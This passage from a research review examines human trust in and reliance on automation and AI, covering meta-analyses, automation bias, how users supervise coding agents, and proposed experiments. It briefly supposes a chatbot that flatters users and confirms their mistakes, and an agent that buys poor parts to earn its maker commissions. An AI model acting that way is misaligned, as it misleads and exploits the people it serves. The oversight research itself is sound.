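Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, provide the broadest evidence about trust itself. They usually report effects in one of two forms. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average trust of two groups, divided by the standard deviation *s*:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

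The other form is the correlation, *r*, between trust and some other factor.

Peter Hancock co-wrote three meta-analyses of the factors that affect trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of robots and deliberately left out studies of decision aids. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation of all kinds, and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) extended it to AI.

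| Meta-analysis | Kind of system | Studies | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Robots | 10 correlational, 11 experimental | *r* = 0.26, *d* = 0.71 |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Automation in general | 16 correlational, 30 experimental | *r* = 0.34, *g* = 0.48 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms | 65 articles | Factors in the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust |

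The *g* in the second row is *d* corrected for small samples. Subtracting one row from another does not give a consistent difference between trust in robots and trust in automation, because the experimental results show a larger effect for robots (0.71 against 0.48) while the correlations show a larger one for automation (0.34 against 0.26).

Subtracting these figures doesn't work because none of them measures how much people trust a robot or an autopilot. Each is an average of how strongly trust responded to whatever the researchers studied. Two bodies of research in which people respond identically can therefore have different averages, solely because the researchers chose to study different things. For example, if trust has a correlation of 0.34 with a machine's performance and 0.05 with its appearance, the average is 0.25 when 70% of the results concern performance and the rest concern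 appearance, but 0.14 when only 30% concern performance.

The measured effect also depends on how much reliability differs between conditions. If trust rises by 0.2 standard deviations for every ten percentage points of reliability, an experiment that compares 60% with 90% will produce a *d* of 0.6, while one that compares 80% with 90% will produce 0.2. Researchers who study robots may simply have used more extreme failures.

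Differences in which results are significant can also mislead. Across the ten robot studies, the correlation between trust and the robot's performance was 0.34, but correlations with characteristics of the person (0.09) and the environment (0.11) were too small to distinguish from zero. Kaplan and colleagues, with 65 studies, found that all three kinds of factor predicted trust in AI. This difference may reflect the number of studies rather than a greater role for the user in trusting AI, since 65 studies may reveal a weak correlation that ten cannot. Hancock and colleagues warned that their result could change as more studies appeared. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an update by a team that again included Hancock, found significant factors in the person and the context for robots too.

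The National Academies identify several findings that have stayed consistent across reviews since 2004. Trust involves both analysis and feeling, it affects decisions to rely on a machine, and it depends on the person, the machine and their surroundings. These findings probably hold for AI, but they are so general that they would likely hold for almost any machine.

Kaplan and colleagues found that an AI system's reliability predicted how much people trusted it, as it had for older machines. Other factors also predicted trust, including some that have no bearing on how well the AI performs. They suggest that designers can use the results to produce more or less trust "as they require". In *Trust in AI*, a talk to the National Academies, Hancock (2021) said more bluntly that the model could increase trust "even in malevolent systems". A designer who raises trust in a poor system by making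 it look friendlier worsens calibration, the match between people's trust and the system's performance.

In the same talk, Hancock called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare". This is compatible with the 1,156 articles that Benk and colleagues counted, because Hancock's team used stricter criteria. They required articles to analyze trust in AI as an outcome at least once and to report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. A more recent meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers over 119,000 people, but it concerns whether they accept AI, and people can accept a system they do not trust.

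None of this work can replace a direct comparison of trust in different kinds of machines. In 2011 Hancock and colleagues noted that few researchers, if any, had compared trust in a robot with trust in another automated machine. A meta-analysis of robots and a meta-analysis of algorithms involve different tasks, participants and questionnaires as well as different machines, and no statistical correction fully removes these differences.

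### Changing only the name

People may also respond to the words "artificial intelligence" rather than to anything the machine does. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, in two experiments with 397 and 622 people. They gave everyone the same descriptions of decision-making systems but varied the name, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

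The effect of the name makes it harder to compare old studies with new ones. Suppose people rate their trust in the plant's alarm at 5.0 out of 7 when an experimenter calls it "automatic". If the word "AI" adds 0.4 to any rating, and people trust the classifier 0.4 less than the alarm because nobody can read its rule, then the classifier will also score 5.0 when it is called "AI". The experimenter would report no difference between automation and AI, although both the name and the machine affected the ratings. If the two machines were identical, the name alone could produce a difference.

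Langer and colleagues asked people to judge descriptions, so their results concern trust before use. The effect of a name may fade once people watch a system work, as the effect of a stated accuracy did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. But first impressions influence whether people try a system. Endsley would discourage developers from using "intelligent" and "autonomous" in names, because these words may lead people to expect more than the system can do.

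### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have long asked whether people prefer advice from a machine or from a person, and the results of two well-known studies seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human.

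Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. They then calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kg, receives the advice "80 kg" and changes her answer to 74 kg has moved four-tenths of the way toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.4.

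Differences in what people knew explain part of the conflict. In the first study, aversion appeared among people who had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which participants in the second generally hadn't. The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which resembles John Lee's finding that people weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves.

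The type of decision also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, proposes the Capability–Personalization Framework, in which people prefer AI if they believe both that it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to them. Otherwise, they prefer the human. A patient might welcome an AI reading of her X-ray and still want a doctor to discuss whether surgery suits her life. The framework also explains why results can go out of date, because people's beliefs about what AI can do change as the systems improve.

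Automation researchers knew of a similar pattern before either of these studies. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people expected an automated aid to outperform a human one, but after working with it, many preferred to rely on themselves. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember the machines' errors.

It can be reasonable to lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person. A rule-based alarm that fails on one case will fail on every identical case until someone fixes it, whereas a colleague who makes the same error may just have been tired. We can therefore learn more from one error by the alarm than from one by the colleague. A learning-based system falls somewhere between the two, because its next version may no longer make the error, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow.

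People also differ in ways that average trust scores do not show. According to the National Academies, when highly reliable automation fails, people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, and their general tendency to trust does not explain well which group they end up in. Reporting only the average would therefore suggest a moderate loss of trust that hardly anyone experienced.

### Automation bias with language models

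Unlike aversion, which is a reaction to errors people have seen, automation bias involves errors they miss. Qadir and Mumtaz cite reviews of earlier advisory systems in which wrong advice made people 26% more likely to decide incorrectly. Someone who would be wrong 20% of the time alone would be wrong about 25% of the time when given wrong advice. Trials with professionals suggest that language models can have a considerably larger effect.

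*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

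The training did not protect the doctors. But the other half saw correct advice in every case, and no group worked without advice. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, and only the first is automation bias. The model was also wrong in half of the cases, which is more often than one would expect of a system a hospital had chosen.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4, 758 in all. On a business problem that the researchers had designed so that the model would probably get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. On other tasks, which suited the model, using it improved the consultants' work.

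A newer model than GPT-4 might well solve the problem in the experiment. This would not remove automation bias, since any model fails at some tasks. If Endsley is right, people will be less prepared for those failures when they are rarer.

Professionals can also ignore correct advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 with their usual reference works or the reference works alone. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 may have helped so little because some doctors dismissed good suggestions and others put their questions less skilfully than the researchers did.

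Misuse and disuse both appear with language models, but errors of omission look different. An alarm that misses a fault stays silent, and an operator can learn that silence doesn't always mean all is well. A chatbot that overlooks a disease still produces a fluent list of other diseases that looks complete. Endsley suggests that people start from an AI system's recommendation and look for evidence to confirm it, which would make a plausible list with one item missing particularly hard to correct.

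It is less clear what people do after they discover an error. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of risky decisions and concluded that people may report less trust without relying on the system much less. This conclusion depends heavily on an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, the only one of the six that deliberately introduced AI errors. Trust and reliance are also measured on different scales. If trust falls by one point on a seven-point scale and people accept the advice in 70% of cases instead of 75%, one cannot say which fell more without converting both to a common scale. It would be more informative to compare each person's reliance after the error with the reliance that the system's accuracy justified.

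### How developers supervise coding agents

In most of these experiments, a person receives one piece of advice and makes one decision. Someone who supervises an AI agent has to decide how closely to watch a long series of actions. Programmers were among the first to do this every day, and Anthropic has published figures on how they supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks permission before actions such as editing a file, but users can let it act without asking.

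Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to watch the work and intervene when necessary instead of approving each step.

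This is plausible, but the figures also fit less reassuring explanations. The share of turns that users interrupt for good reason is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users notice. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and users learn to notice 90% of the errors instead of 50%, these interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. They rise by the same amount if users still notice only 50% of errors but start setting tasks on which the agent goes wrong in 18% of turns. Users would then be no better at supervising the agent, and would miss errors in 9% of turns instead of 5%.

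The experienced users are also a selected group, because people who distrusted the agent or found it useless probably gave up long before their 750th session. And users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once they switch approval off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from users who object as often as before but can no longer do so by refusing permission.

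People can use AI tools often and stay critical of their output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of AI programming tools accepted few initial suggestions. But rejecting a suggestion of a few lines is easier than judging half an hour of an agent's work, so the survey is weak evidence that frequent users of agents stay critical too.

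V and colleagues add a problem that older research rarely had to consider, that of trusting several AI agents that build on each other's work. In some software projects, one agent writes the requirements, another designs the program, a third writes the code and a fourth tests it. A developer who approves the design without reading it line by line relies on the second agent every time she accepts code from the third. If five agents work in sequence, each independently introduces an error 5% of the time, and no later agent corrects it, the final product is free of errors only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. A developer whose trust in each agent matched its reliability could therefore still trust the final product too much.

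### Can developers tell whether the AI helps?

Experience improves trust only if people can judge the results. In a 2025 trial, the nonprofit METR randomly assigned whether 16 experienced developers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers expected the tools to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

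METR's later work weakens the first half of this result. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and published early estimates in February 2026. Developers from the original trial seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. METR considered them unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers had declined to submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial therefore does not show that current tools slow programmers down.

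The follow-up does not refute the separate finding that the developers got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they had done the work themselves. Endsley's meta-analysis found a similarly poor match between felt and measured situation awareness. A developer's confidence that she is supervising an agent well might likewise be poor evidence that she is.

### Is less checking complacent?

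Moray's objection to the word "complacency" applies here too, and the rule for checking the repair agent's orders can also be used to determine which of a coding agent's actions a developer should check. Suppose an ordinary edit has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong edit takes 30 minutes to repair, and a check takes one minute. The developer should check, because each check saves an average of three minutes of repair. If months of experience justify lowering her estimate of the chance to 1%, a check saves an average of only 18 seconds of repair, so she should stop checking ordinary edits.

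An action that could delete a customer database warrants more checking than an ordinary edit. If the mistake would create 10,000 minutes of work, even a 1% chance of it justifies a check of up to 100 minutes. A developer can sensibly let the agent make ordinary edits while reviewing any action it could not undo. If she instead approves everything in advance because the edits went well, she is extending her trust from one kind of action to another without evidence. Anthropic's percentages for full approval do not by themselves distinguish between these two behaviors, since a session might have contained no dangerous actions.

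The developer also needs to know the chance of an error, and she learns little about it from actions she doesn't check. If she stops checking ordinary edits in March and an update in April makes them worse, her record will still show few errors in May. Occasional checks on actions she expects to be fine would not be worth the effort for those actions alone, but they would keep her estimate up to date.

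On balance, Anthropic's figures count against the simplest version of complacency, in which experienced users stop watching. Such users would interrupt less often, unless the agent's errors had become much more obvious. The figures don't show whether users watch closely enough, because they leave out the errors that users missed. The table sorts the main findings of automation research by how well they hold for AI.

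| Finding about automation | With AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability raises trust | Holds | Kaplan and colleagues find it across several kinds of AI |
| People follow a machine that is wrong | Holds | Consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a task that misled it |
| People lose skills they stop using | Probably holds | Doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after working with it, but chance did not assign the periods |
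| People monitor reliable machines poorly | Probably holds | The cause lies in the supervisor's job, though good counts of missed agent errors are scarce |
| People turn against a machine after its errors | Changes | The response varies with the task, the alternative and the person |
| A missed problem appears as silence | Changes | A chatbot can omit something and still give an answer that looks complete |
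| Trust concerns one person and one machine | Changes | Developers may rely on a chain of agents whose work they never see |
| People check less as they gain experience | Untested as a sign of complacency | Records of approvals and interruptions leave out the errors that nobody noticed |
| People trust rule-based and learning-based systems alike when both perform equally well | Untested by the meta-analyses | Tasks, questionnaires and names differ along with the machines |

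## What studies would close the gap?

### Measuring reliance when it matters

A log of approvals and interruptions doesn't show what people would have done without the system. To find that out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had each participant answer first, then answer again after seeing the system's advice. They counted only cases where the first answer and the advice differed, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one the person relied on.

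They calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the system's answer when she was wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the system was wrong.

Suppose a technician at the pump plant diagnoses 200 pumps before seeing the classifier's labels. Her diagnosis matches the label for 140 pumps, and 130 of those diagnoses are right. In 40 cases only the classifier is right, and she switches to its label in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In 20 cases only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. A colleague with the same 200 pumps and the same first answers switches in 36 of the 40 cases and keeps his answer in 14 of the 20, so his scores are 0.90 and 0.70, respectively.

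Both technicians end up agreeing with the classifier on 182 pumps, or 91%, so a study that measured only agreement would find no difference between them. But she gets 168 pumps right and he gets 180, compared with 170 for the classifier alone. Letting her overrule the classifier therefore slightly reduces accuracy, while letting him do so increases it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair does better than either the person or the system would alone, and by that definition only his reliance is appropriate.

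Neither rate alone shows how well someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in a share *q* of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of *q* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *q*, which always add up to 1. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 therefore measures this ability. The technician's excess is 0.15 and her colleague's is 0.60, so he is much better at telling good advice from bad.

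The two rates can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed only features, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The baselines differ, so we cannot simply add the two results, but they are what we would expect if examples just made people switch more often.

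*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar problem. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

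If researchers leave out the cases of agreement, both rates may look excellent for a chatbot that flatters its user and confirms her mistakes, because it will rarely disagree with her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed measure. Ten studies used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that compares only the advice with the final answer. The other two sorted their results into all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, piece of advice and final answer. That approach would detect the problem with the flattering chatbot, at least if the researchers also knew what the user would have concluded without it.

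Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Twenty of the 22 studies asked for one, and Buçinca and colleagues used the same design as one way to make people think before accepting advice. Relative self-reliance may therefore be higher in the laboratory than at a plant where the label appears straight away. Researchers could check this by asking for a first answer in a random subset of cases and comparing people's final accuracy with and without it.

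### The case against studying trust

If researchers can measure reliance this precisely, they might not need to study trust. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) proposed shifting research towards people's behaviour and the decisions behind it. They cite operators who reported high trust in a machine and then worked by hand, and others who reported low trust but overused poor automation when busy.

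*Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, a short essay by a researcher who had led the design of experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, accepts that trust exists but calls its level at any one time "irrelevant to joint system performance". It adds that nobody can measure trust in real time or deliberately control it.

Studying behaviour has been useful. Drnec and colleagues describe research that distinguishes between assuming all is well when an alarm is silent and acting when it sounds. Missed faults mainly make operators check the machine more while the alarm is silent, while false alarms make them slower to act when it sounds. Researchers found this difference without asking anyone about trust, and a single trust rating would have combined the two responses.

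Trust ratings are also weak predictors of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they would rely on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. This accounts for 18% of the variation, which is far too little to predict what one person will do in a given case but suggests that attitudes are relevant.

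The essay's own alternative still depends on trust. Its author's team built a driving simulator that predicted whether a person would use an automated driving aid, calculated whether that would be a good decision, and displayed a signal if it would not. When people followed the signal, they and the aid performed better together and the people had less work to do. But drivers have to decide whether to follow the signal, which is itself advice from a machine, and those who distrust it will get no benefit.

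Attitudes also matter where there is no behaviour to measure yet. If a hospital refuses to buy a diagnostic system, researchers cannot observe how its doctors would have relied on it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring people's trust before they first use a system, so that designers can spot likely problems early. The National Academies think researchers already equate trust with reliance too often, and so neglect how people and machines settle conflicts between goals. This is nearly the opposite of Drnec and colleagues' complaint.

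Asking people why they rely on a system would also help with oversight. Suppose two technicians each accept 90% of the classifier's labels, one because she trusts it and the other because he has no time to check. If the plant hires more staff, he will probably start checking and she will not. A manager who had recorded only their acceptance rates could not predict this difference.

Experiments should make reliance the main outcome and measure trust as one possible cause. Trust ratings would be worth collecting if they helped predict how people's reliance changes when the workload, the stakes or the system changes. If they don't, the critics will have been right for practical purposes.

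### What two research agendas asked for

The National Academies set out six objectives for research on trust in 2022. Some have attracted much more work than others.

| Objective | Progress since 2022 |
|---|---|
| How situations and goals affect trust | Some: researchers have begun to vary how far an AI adviser's values match the user's |
| How trust changes when people can direct the machine | Little: Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have neglected people's ability to contest or change AI advice |
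| Cooperation as a measure of trust | Unclear: reviews of reliance on advice leave such studies out |
| Distrust as something separate from trust | Some: Razin and Feigh examined the question but did not settle it |
| Models of how trust changes over time | Good, but in short experiments: Strickland and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues tracked beliefs about reliability |
| Trust across networks of people and machines | Little: V and colleagues describe the problem for coding agents but do not solve it |

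To model how trust changes, the National Academies suggest learning from research on marriage, in which psychologists used differential equations to describe how each partner's behaviour affects the other's. When a chatbot adapts to its user, such equations would fit better than John Lee and Moray's, in which only the operator's trust responds to what happened before. On distrust, the National Academies propose that people may switch between looking for reasons to trust and looking for signs of hostility. For example, an operator who suspects that someone has hacked her system is looking for signs of hostility as well as lowering her estimate of the system's reliability.

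Konaev and colleagues listed seven directions for military research a year earlier. They wanted more experiments under operational conditions and joint research with allied countries. They also asked which aspects of transparency matter most, how explanations interact with reliability, how workload and uncertainty affect calibration, and how reliable a system must be before people should trust it.

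Researchers have worked most on explanations, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve reliance, many of which used explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. How reliable automation must be at minimum is still an open question. Drnec and colleagues report that most people keep using automation, and benefit from it, if its errors are predictable and its error rate is no higher than about 30%. But this describes what people tolerate, and a missile battery that misidentified 30% of aircraft would be unacceptable.

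Researchers have made less progress on operational conditions. In 96 papers on trust calibration, Wischnewski and colleagues found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Their search ended in 2022, too early for the CSET agenda to have had much effect. But *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still argued that researchers examine trust in AI too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods.

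Neither agenda says what result would count for or against the theory that AI research inherited. Five designs could produce such results.

### Three machines under one name

The most direct test would vary only the kind of machine people use for the same task. Participants would repair simulated pumps with help from a system that the experimenter always calls "the assistant". For one group it would follow fixed rules, for another it would learn from confirmed repairs, and for a third it would plan its own tests and repairs to keep the pump running. In every group, the assistant would end by proposing a repair, which participants could accept or replace with their own. The experimenter would truthfully describe how each assistant worked.

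The assistants need to be right equally often, say in 80% of cases. But if the learning assistant improves from 70% to 90% while the rule-based one stays at 80%, any difference in reliance might come from the improvement. The study therefore needs a fourth group with a rule-based assistant that improves at the same pace because someone repairs its faulty sensors one by one.

Researchers would measure the two reliance rates throughout, then present faults that are new to both the participant and the assistant. If people rely equally on equally accurate assistants, for both familiar and unfamiliar faults, the older theory does not need to treat learning or goals separately. If they expect the learning assistant to handle unfamiliar faults better than the improving rule-based one, even though the two have identical records, then how a machine works affects reliance in a way that its performance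 cannot explain.

Langer and colleagues came closest with the reverse design, keeping a system's description the same and changing its name. Biswas and colleagues controlled a simulated assistant's reliability exactly but didn't compare it with another kind of machine.

### Updates on a planned date

Experimenters usually try to keep the system the same until the study ends. A study of updates would replace the classifier halfway through for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Half of each group would read a notice that the engineers had serviced the system and that its accuracy might have changed. The notice would be true for everyone who read it if the engineers serviced both versions.

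The new version should be right as often as the old one overall, but wrong about different faults. Researchers could then compare how much participants rely on the classifier in cases where the update corrected its answer, made it wrong or left it unchanged. After each case, they would also ask participants how likely the classifier was to be right next time.

If the older theory is adequate, people will respond to an unannounced update much as they do to a pump fault, trusting the machine less after errors and more as it succeeds. Notifying them of the update should then make little difference. But if the notice makes people discard what they knew about the old version, or doubt the classifier even on cases the update didn't affect, a model of trust based only on successes and failures will not predict this. Researchers would have to add people's beliefs about whether they are still dealing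 with the same machine.

Bansal and colleagues have already replaced a classifier partway through an experiment, but they measured team performance, not trust. Strickland and colleagues modelled how people's estimates follow unannounced changes in reliability. Combining the two methods and adding a notice of the change would be fairly easy, so this is perhaps the best of the five designs to try soon.

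### Planted errors in everyday work

Relative self-reliance is hard to measure when the system is rarely wrong. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a technician is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the technician will be right and the classifier wrong in only 4% of cases. She would have to diagnose 500 pumps to encounter 20 such cases.

In a laboratory study, Schemmer and colleagues got enough AI errors to study by choosing the cases. They asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate. An ordinary sample of 16 reviews would have contained about two errors, but they picked 16 of which the classifier got eight wrong. Participants therefore received much less accurate advice than the classifier would normally give.

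Researchers could plant a few errors in real work over many months. Suppose the software falsifies one label in 50 and corrects it before a crew acts on it. A technician who sees 40 labels a day would see about 16 planted errors in a month of 20 working days, and 50 technicians would see 800. Because the researchers would know about every planted error, they could count the ones that people missed. Claude Code's records of approvals and interruptions don't include missed errors.

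Researchers could also vary how reliable the system seems by planting one error in 50 for some technicians and one in 200 for others. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts that the second group will catch a smaller share of the errors, and that the gap will not close with experience. If technicians instead learn where the classifier tends to fail and catch more errors each month, experience with a learning system has an effect that Endsley's account does not predict. The same technicians should also monitor a rule-based alarm with planted errors, so that researchers can tell whether the result is specific to learning systems.

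Airports already use a version of this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. This also helps keep screeners alert, which would be a problem in a study because people who expect planted errors may watch more closely than they otherwise would. Planting errors less often would reduce this problem but make the study longer.

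### An adviser with something to gain

An experiment could test whether an agent's goals affect trust separately from its ability by comparing two agents that make equally expensive bad choices for different reasons. Participants would let an agent buy parts for them and would keep any money left over. In one group, the agent would sometimes choose a poor part by mistake. In the other, it would choose equally poor parts at the same points, but from companies that pay the agent's maker a commission. Both groups would learn afterwards why the agent made each bad choice.

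If people rely on both agents equally after the same losses, their trust follows performance, and researchers can treat a conflict of interest as another source of error. If the group whose agent earns a commission delegates less, or takes longer to resume delegating after the commission ends, then purpose affects trust separately from performance, as Lee and See's theory allows.

The experiment should also include parts that the sponsoring company doesn't make. The sponsorship wouldn't bias the second agent's choice of those parts, so a careful participant would trust the agent more with them than with parts the sponsor makes. A participant who refuses to let the agent buy anything distrusts it too broadly, as the people supervising a faulty drone did.

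In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasons matched their own to different degrees. This is close to the proposed design because an adviser can recommend what a person wants while having different values. But an adviser with different values does not necessarily work for someone else. Schemmer and colleagues associate advice that serves the adviser's own goal mainly with earlier research, such as studies of financial advisers who want a bonus, and say AI advisers are now often designed to improve people's decisions. That may be true of a hospital's diagnostic system, but it is risky to assume it of a shopping agent.

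### One questionnaire for two kinds of machine

Any comparison of trust ratings assumes that people understand the questions in the same way for both machines. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. For each statement in a questionnaire, they model a person's answer as

answer = *τ* + *λ* × trust + random error,

where *τ* is the statement's starting level and *λ* is how strongly answers to it follow trust. To compare average trust in an alarm with average trust in a classifier, *τ* and *λ* must be the same for both.

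Suppose people trust the alarm and the classifier equally, at 4.0 out of 7, and rate three statements about each. If they understand "dependable" differently for the classifier and so rate the statement containing that word 0.6 points higher, the classifier's average will be 4.2. The researcher would then wrongly report that people trust the classifier more.

To test for this, researchers would randomly assign people to work with a rule-based or a learning system on the same task and then give them the same questionnaire. They would fit the model twice, once with *τ* and *λ* equal for both systems and once with them free to differ. If the two versions fit about equally well, researchers can compare new scores with decades of old ones. If *τ* or *λ* differs for only a few statements, they can base the comparison on the rest. If most statements differ, the old and new averages don't measure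 the same thing, and a meta-analysis can't make them comparable.

Beltrão and colleagues use a questionnaire that has already passed part of this test across countries, though not across kinds of machine. They gave it to 711 people who had watched videos about police use of facial recognition and 227 who had watched a news report about paying by face. Everyone also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from complete trust to none. Among the 711, questionnaire scores differed reliably between all seven descriptions. Among the 227, scores differed reliably only after the researchers merged neighbouring descriptions into four groups, perhaps because the sample was too small to distinguish seven levels.

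They recommend that designers aim for moderate to high trust rather than the maximum. That is reasonable for a typical product, but no questionnaire score is right for every system, because moderate trust is too much for a classifier that does no better than chance.

### How many people it takes

Small samples would make most of these designs useless. If each person makes one decision, the number needed in each group to detect a difference between two reliance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly

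*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Researchers need about 350 people in each group to tell a rate of 0.70 from one of 0.60. That gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, while limiting the chance of a false positive to 5%.

But most of the questions here are about whether an effect differs between machines, and those need far more people. Suppose an announcement changes reliance from 0.60 to 0.70 for the learning system but leaves it at 0.60 for the rule-based one. There are now four groups, and the uncertainty in all four affects the result:

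*n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 730.

That is about 730 people in each group, or more than 2,900 in all. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. Wischnewski and colleagues found averages of 232 for online studies and 72 for laboratory studies.

Asking each person for several decisions reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, 20 decisions each would cut the 730 people needed per group to about 175. But if the person is right and the system is wrong in only two of those 20 decisions, measuring relative self-reliance would still require about 440 people per group.

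Showing that people rely equally on two machines is harder still. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, the data were consistent with either a fall from 40% to about 32% or a rise to about 44% in how often people override wrong advice. To conclude that two rates near 65% are within five percentage points of each other, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, with each person making one decision.

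Few laboratories could pay for this alone, but several could run the same experiment and combine their results. It would make sense to test the questionnaire first, because it adds only a few minutes to each participant's task and the other designs can then use the statements that pass. Finding experts may be harder than finding money. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who are easy to recruit online but have never been held responsible for a broken pump.

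### Retired models, private logs and harmless errors

A company may withdraw a model before researchers publish their results. Researchers can guard against this by saving every output that participants saw and by using models that anyone can download and keep. They could also simulate the AI with scripted answers, as seven of the 22 studies did. That makes an experiment easy to repeat, but a script will leave out any kind of error that its writer did not think of.

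Researchers should report how the system behaved as well as its name. A finding that people relied on version 4 in 70% of cases will be of little use once that version is replaced. If the study also reports that the system was right on 95% of bearings and 60% of inlets, and that it changed once without notice, the finding could still help someone who uses its successor.

The longest records of people working with AI belong to the companies that sell it, and those companies can choose what to publish. Outside researchers could publish an analysis plan in advance and have the company run it on its own logs. The company would keep its users' data private but agree to release the result whatever it was. Even complete logs would leave out people who tried the system and gave up, so the company would also have to follow everyone who started in a given month.

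It may also be hard to recruit people willing to work without AI for comparison, as METR found with its developers. The studies of updates and planted errors avoid this problem because all participants keep the tool.

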